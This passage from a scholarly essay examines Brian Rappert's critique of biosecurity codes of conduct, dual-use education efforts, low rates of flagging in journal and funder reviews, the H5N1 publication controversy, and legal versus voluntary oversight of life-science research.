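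This concession is honest but does not answer the objection. A black bar shows that an author has removed something, but it does not assure readers that the rest is fair. The method suits Rappert's aim of conveying what it was like to work among secrets, but it is much weaker as evidence of what governments thought about codes. For that, readers need documents or other witnesses.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher printed two endorsements, from the sociologist of science Wenda Bauchspies and from Thomas Nash, a campaigner against cluster munitions, who called the book "compelling and hilarious". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are poor evidence of how other scholars received it.

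### The argument over codes

Rappert judged codes more directly in the 2011 paper. He thought the results were poor when measured by the number of codes or their effect on scientists' behaviour: "High input for low output". But he also thought that the discussion of codes, which he called "codes talk", had brought scientific organisations into a subject they had mostly ignored and given them a reason to attend treaty meetings once reserved largely for security officials. He had worked with people in the science academies of Ukraine, Israel, Uganda and Britain who cited the InterAcademy Panel's principles to justify spending time on biosecurity.

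Advocates wanted codes to do more than this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) toolkit on codes presents them as voluntary, "grass roots" efforts and follows the American advisory board in treating scientists' attention to their own research as the most important means of oversight. This is reasonable, since an outside inspector cannot watch every experiment and the researcher is the first to see an unexpected result, but it depends on scientists knowing what to look for. In a chapter of McLaughlin and Nixdorff's *BWPP Biological Weapons Reader* (2009), Robert Mathews and John Webb wrote that the vast majority still did not, despite the relevant passages in some codes. But they cited Dando and Rappert's 2005 seminar paper for this, so their statement does not independently confirm the finding or show what codes had achieved since.

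The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin made a more fundamental criticism in *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?* She accepted that codes might make biologists more aware of the problem but, like Rappert in 2003, doubted that they could stop a weapons programme. In the twentieth century tens of thousands of microbiologists had worked in secret state programmes, and very few renounced what they had done. These scientists lived in closed communities that protected them from criticism and made the work seem normal. One Soviet microbiologist, whose work on a more virulent strain of tularaemia had been disrupted, complained in his memoirs of bad management and wasted effort.

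Guillemin wanted stronger laws. Many states had not passed the domestic legislation that the BTWC requires, and no treaty made it a crime for an individual to help develop biological weapons. She blamed the United States for promoting voluntary measures after it had rejected a binding agreement in 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *Critical Guidance*, the draft agreement would have required states to declare certain activities and facilities and would have allowed site visits.

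Guillemin's history is strong evidence against relying on a code to deter a government's own weapons scientists. It has less bearing on university biologists who publish their work openly and do not expect anyone to misuse it. Declarations and site visits might expose a secret factory, but they would not have helped the Australian researchers decide what to do with the mousepox result. So neither a code nor the rejected agreement could replace the other. Her criticism is most convincing as a complaint that governments took up codes, which demanded less of them, and neglected the agreement.

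Rappert wrote that government representatives praised codes in prepared statements, but that in private he met very few people who believed in them. Readers cannot check this claim, although the published summaries of the British Foreign Office's meetings give it some support. In 2003 officials assumed that a code was desirable and asked how to take it forward. By 2006 "the imperative was to keep the issue alive and under discussion", and in 2008 participants were considering lessons from history. Rappert noticed that the sequence would make more sense in reverse, and that each meeting brought in newcomers, including practising researchers in 2006, for whom the discussion was not yet repetitive.

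To explain why people kept discussing codes, Rappert drew on the anthropologist Michael Taussig's work on shamanism. Taussig had argued that exposing a healer's trick need not destroy faith in healing, because it can lead people to look for the genuine secret. Rappert thought doubt about codes worked similarly, since people who voiced it usually then asked for wider discussion or more varied codes. He wondered whether his own criticism was helping to keep codes on the agenda.

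The comparison is hard to test, because both praise and criticism can count as signs that the cycle is continuing. Rappert admitted that it does not explain how such beliefs fade, and he chose not to pursue more ordinary explanations such as institutional inertia and geopolitics. Those may be enough to explain why the discussions continued. States had put codes on the treaty's agenda for 2005 and 2008, so delegations had to discuss them whether or not they expected much to result. A voluntary code was also one of the few subjects that the United States and the supporters of a binding agreement could still meet to discuss.

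## Teaching, review and the limits of self-governance since 2006

Rappert and his colleagues thought the seminars worked, but each reached only about 30 people. In 2006 they began turning the seminars into materials that others could teach from. Meanwhile, journals and funders had started to review research for possible misuse, and they needed scientists who could recognise a danger.

### Teaching without the moderators

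On 28 March 2006 Dando and Rappert held their seminar at the New York Academy of Sciences, which put a video of it on the web. They linked each slide to notes that explained why they had asked the question and included anonymous exchanges from other seminars, so that viewers would see arguments nobody had made in New York. They admitted that the discussion was less lively than most, partly because of the recording equipment. Viewers also miss the most important part of the seminar, having to give reasons for their opinions.

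Marie Chevrier of the University of Texas at Dallas, who had watched three of the American seminars, helped to design a role-play exercise for students, whose opinions were likely to be more alike than those of a mixed department. The designers based its eleven characters, including an eminent professor, a science reporter and a police officer, on what they had heard in the seminars. Each player received a page that described their character but did not prescribe answers.

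The designers tried the role-playing exercise at an American university with 22 people, two to each role. Participants liked it, but young graduate students were still reluctant to assert themselves in front of confident professors, and some players found it hard to argue for opinions they did not share. The designers revised the instructions so that players could speak for their character and then say that they disagreed. They also put more information on the slides, because an ordinary lecturer would not know the policy debate, and made the prompts "Why?" and "What implications?" appear after each question. The pilot collected participants' reactions but did not test what they had learned.

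The seminars also continued. Dando (2008), in *Building a BTWC Education Module for Life Scientists*, reported a total of about 90 seminars in 13 countries by December 2007. If the later audiences were as large as the earlier ones, fewer than 3,000 people attended. Dando also described a workshop in South Africa in late 2007, where about 16 people planned an online module for the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation there. They wanted to begin with a case study, perhaps of a scientist whose work runs into an unexpected security problem, and use it to introduce the history of biological weapons, the treaty and national law.

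Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) report in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* that the University of Bradford produced its own online module and, in 2011, a course for people who would teach the subject. A free online course that the University of Bath and the company Biosecure launched in 2018 had attracted over 6,000 learners by early 2024, more than twice the probable audience of the seminars.

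Governments have spent little on this kind of teaching. Between 2017 and 2022, members of an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction paid for 311 biological security projects worth over $1.6 billion. Millett and colleagues found only seven that were mainly meant to educate students or young professionals about misuse and responsible science. Together these cost less than $4 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

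### What scientists know now

Greene, Relman and Palmer published the most detailed recent survey in *Unmet Expectations* (2025). In early 2022 they emailed 347 people at a prestigious American university who worked in laboratories that alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They analysed 127 responses after discarding those from people who rushed or failed attention checks. Most respondents answered questions about only one of three kinds of risk: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of a laboratory's biological material, or the release of information that helps someone cause harm.

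Respondents said how often a typical scientist in the field should consider each risk, and how often they did so themselves. Among postdocs, students and staff, only one of 24 considered deliberate misuse as often as they thought a typical scientist should, and four of 22 did so for the release of information. The most common answer in both groups was that they never or almost never considered the risk. Seventy per cent of respondents had received training on accidents, but only 13 per cent had received any on deliberate misuse and 7 per cent, or about two people, on the release of information.

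Of these respondents, 93 per cent agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial duty to consider the release of information. But most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from spending time on information risks. On a five-point scale, they rated the burden of dealing with these risks at 2.4 while designing a project and 3.3 while writing it up. This supports considering the risks early, before a scientist has years of work and a publication at stake.

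Awareness also depends on the field. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions that the Swiss Academy of Sciences organised with 46 scientists in the hope of writing a code of conduct. Those who worked with dangerous microbes, and some in synthetic biology, already discussed misuse regularly. The others thought awareness was low among their colleagues and students, and even among biosafety officers. Most participants doubted that a code would be useful. Some found existing codes too restrictive, while others wanted more specific rules. Nearly all preferred education and open discussion, so the academy published a brochure instead.

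Students are no better prepared. In a 2022 survey based on iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition for student teams, only 41 per cent of respondents understood the term "dual-use", and over half said their university did not teach the subject. These studies asked different people different questions, so they cannot show a trend since 2005. Millett and colleagues quote another 2022 survey, of education projects, which found no significant improvement. Dando has campaigned for such education for two decades, but the American and Swiss results support his view.

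There is much less evidence on whether teaching changes what scientists do. In the nearest test, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 49 recent iGEM participants and 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real projects from past competitions. The students rated each project's risk after reading about it, and again after working through detailed questions about possible harms and benefits. On average their ratings did not change. This is a weak test of teaching, since the students completed a questionnaire rather than a course, and the researchers measured opinions rather than conduct. But it suggests that a longer questionnaire will not by itself make people see more danger.

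### Why reviews found so little

In early 2003, 32 journal editors, mostly based in America, agreed voluntary guidelines for security review. They would ask for changes to a paper, or reject it, if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". In 2005 three large British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, adopted checks for grant applications. In his 2014 article, Rappert gathered the results and asked why reviewers had found so little research of concern.

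| Reviewer and period | Number examined | Number flagged | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0.019%, or 1 in about 5,300 | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0.038%, or 1 in about 2,600 | None rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | Unknown | Both refused on scientific merit |
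| US National Institutes of Health, early 2012 | 785 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | 1.3%, or 1 in about 79 | Classed as research of concern |

As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had ended with a judgement that the risks outweighed the benefits. Over the same period the United States had spent billions of extra dollars on biodefence, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

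The rates are not directly comparable. Many of the submissions to Nature Publishing Group probably had nothing to do with disease, whereas the National Institutes of Health counted only projects that used dangerous agents. But journals devoted to microbes had the lowest rate, even though one would expect them to have the most cases.

Rappert blamed the design of the reviews as well as the people doing them. Reviewers look at one proposal or paper at a time. Since most experiments add only a little to earlier ones, someone can usually argue that the dangerous part was already known. The 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus, for example, followed a long line of funded work that reviewers could have questioned years earlier. The newest experiments also tend to be the most expensive and difficult to copy, which makes their danger easier to doubt.

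Weighing risks against benefits is harder still, and the guidelines told reviewers to do it without explaining how. In a standard assessment, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A reviewer of dual-use research would have to estimate the chance that unknown people will someday use a particular finding to help make an unspecified weapon, and the harm that would result given the countermeasures available by then. Biologists know little about the abilities and intentions of such people, and there have been too few attacks to provide a baseline.

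Reviewers therefore usually presumed that research was beneficial and expected evidence of its risks, which nearly settled the result in advance. Finding a danger could even make an experiment seem more valuable, because the finding might help scientists prepare a defence. Rappert also found no organised "security community" pressing for restrictions. Some security officials were among those who warned most strongly that controls would damage science.

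Some scientists acted on concerns that no formal review had recorded. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism, such as what they did, whom they worked with or how they communicated it. Only 16 per cent of those approached completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin but, after consulting federal agencies and getting the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed.

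### The H5N1 exception

The main exception was research on H5N1, a bird flu virus. In late 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers showing how a modified form of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details. Forty flu researchers then paused such work for a year.

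The restriction did not last. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured publishing the full papers once public communication had been dealt with, and in late March the American board reversed its advice. The board cited new information that made the work seem less immediately useful for causing harm and more useful to public health. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the board had looked for a way out of a difficult situation rather than making a robust analysis.

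The board said it had used its 2007 framework, but Rappert pointed out that this set out a procedure without a method for measuring risks and benefits. The case also shows that the question can arise late, since both groups had already finished their experiments and the board could decide only how much to tell other people about them.

### Few flags or few dangers?

Under the 2007 framework, the lead scientist on a project decided whether it might be research of concern before the institution reviewed it. Yet few people in the seminars had thought about misuse before. Because the counts so far were low, the board expected few cases and concluded that this first check need not take long. If the counts were low because scientists had been missing dangerous projects, a quick check would go on missing them.

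Authors' ignorance cannot explain all the figures, since journals can also ask their editors and referees to look for problems. But most editors and referees come from the same scientific community as authors and have the same training.

The other explanation is that few projects are dangerous. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2010) reported that scientists' awareness was low, but that many assessments expected the amount of genuinely risky research to be "quite limited". The 2022 survey is consistent with this. Only four respondents worked at the second-highest level of laboratory containment and none at the highest, and most thought their laboratory could do little or no harm.

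Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, give a further reason to think the danger is smaller than it looks. Much of what a scientist needs is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn through practice and working with others and cannot get from a paper. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed when it tried to develop biological weapons. Participants in the seminars had made a similar point, but Rappert drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that if skills spread slowly, it is possible to limit the spread of a capability after publication.

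Both explanations are probably partly true. Most biology poses little direct danger, but a respondent who has never considered misuse is a poor judge of whether a project could be misused. Containment levels are not a reliable guide either, since the mousepox experiment used a virus that does not infect people. An independent check of projects that nobody had flagged would help show how many dangerous ones the reviews miss.

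Marris and colleagues also objected to the emphasis on educating scientists. They accepted that education was worthwhile as part of a larger strategy, but thought the emphasis on it cast scientists as "naive dupes" who hand dangerous knowledge to outsiders. This directs attention away from military funding of biology and from insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the Department of Defense biologist to whom the US authorities attributed the 2001 anthrax letters. How scientists are portrayed also matters in practice, because interviews with British scientists had found them much more willing to help when treated as "guardians".

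The survey evidence supports part of this criticism. Scientists who accept a responsibility but seldom act on it may need time, incentives and someone to consult more than another warning. But they can hardly guard against a danger they haven't been taught to recognise, and very few in the American survey had received such teaching. The seminars partly avoided the problem by asking scientists for their opinions instead of lecturing them.

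### Who should judge?

The University of Maryland's proposal for local, national and international review was meant to reduce reliance on scientists' own judgement. According to Rappert, its designers were concerned about scientists' lack of awareness and their conflict of interest in judging their own work. They wanted independent reviewers with both scientific and security expertise.

Independent reviewers may disagree, however. In the study of iGEM projects, the experts' ratings of two projects covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Their estimates of the share of synthetic biology that could be research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. Eight experts assessed a project to use insects to spread protective viruses among crops, and two of them wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts shared that view, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 24 per cent chance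 (0.75 to the fifth power) of including no one who held it.

Greene and colleagues had deliberately chosen borderline projects and collected individual opinions without discussion, and both choices probably increased the disagreement. But borderline projects are the ones for which a review system needs good judges. Greene and colleagues recommended that panel members write down their opinions before the discussion, so that confident speakers do not sway the rest, and that they explain exactly what harm they expect and how it would happen.

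Rappert doubted that better measurement would solve the problem. He proposed precaution instead, which means that people can discuss a risk or act on it without first proving harm. The mildest version adds some caution to ordinary risk assessment. In a stronger version, people accept that some ignorance will remain and may set rules for whole classes of research. In the strongest, they promote or prohibit entire lines of technology. Osterholm and another former board member, David Relman, used the idea to argue for censoring Fouchier's paper.

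Rappert was more interested in precaution as a way of conducting the discussion. He wanted reviewers to state their assumptions and say who has to prove what. He also wanted governments to ask which lines of research deserve money, and to involve the public, whom officials had mostly treated as a source of misunderstanding. He suggested methods such as scenario analysis, which explores several possible futures without assigning each a probability. These changes would open the choices to discussion long before a finished paper is reviewed. But reviewers would still lack a rule for when to say no, and Rappert acknowledged that precaution had rarely produced clear ones.

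### Law and voluntary rules

Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, distinguishes what scientists must do by law from what they should do under professional norms. International law is strongest on weapons and materials. Besides the BTWC, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to control biological materials to keep them from terrorists. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021) report in *The vital importance of a web of prevention* that, for research, the BTWC's eighth review conference in 2016 only encouraged awareness, training and voluntary codes.

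The newer international texts on research are also voluntary for governments and laboratories. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, the successor to the InterAcademy Panel, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for institutions to use in their own codes. The WHO's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, published in 2022, covers accidents, deliberate misuse and the release of information, and describes scientists' lack of awareness as a "chronic and fundamental challenge".

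Countries differ in how much they rely on scientists to oversee dual-use research. Denmark was one of the first to pass a specific biosecurity law, and its government licenses projects that produce technology of direct use in weapons through a dedicated centre. In 2014 the centre told Rappert that it had not identified any publications of concern, so legal powers do not necessarily lead to more publications being flagged. Germany relies more on its scientists. Since 2014 its main research funder and its national academy have run a joint committee that makes recommendations on security-relevant research and helps universities follow them, according to *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*.

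The United States combines the two approaches by attaching conditions to federal money. A 2012 policy required agencies to review research with certain dangerous agents, and a 2014 policy assigned duties to the institutions doing the research. In 2024 the government merged these rules with those for pathogens that scientists have made more capable of causing a pandemic. Institutions must have a panel of at least five people review research that involves listed agents and types of experiment. The merged policy only encourages scientists to remain vigilant about other research, and it would not have required a review of any of the four iGEM projects.

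On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy took effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, at least until the replacement was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order asked only for a strategy to identify any gaps that needed new legislation.

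The members of the BTWC have also returned to the idea of binding measures. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its subjects include compliance and verification, on which negotiations collapsed in 2001. The members asked the group to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027.
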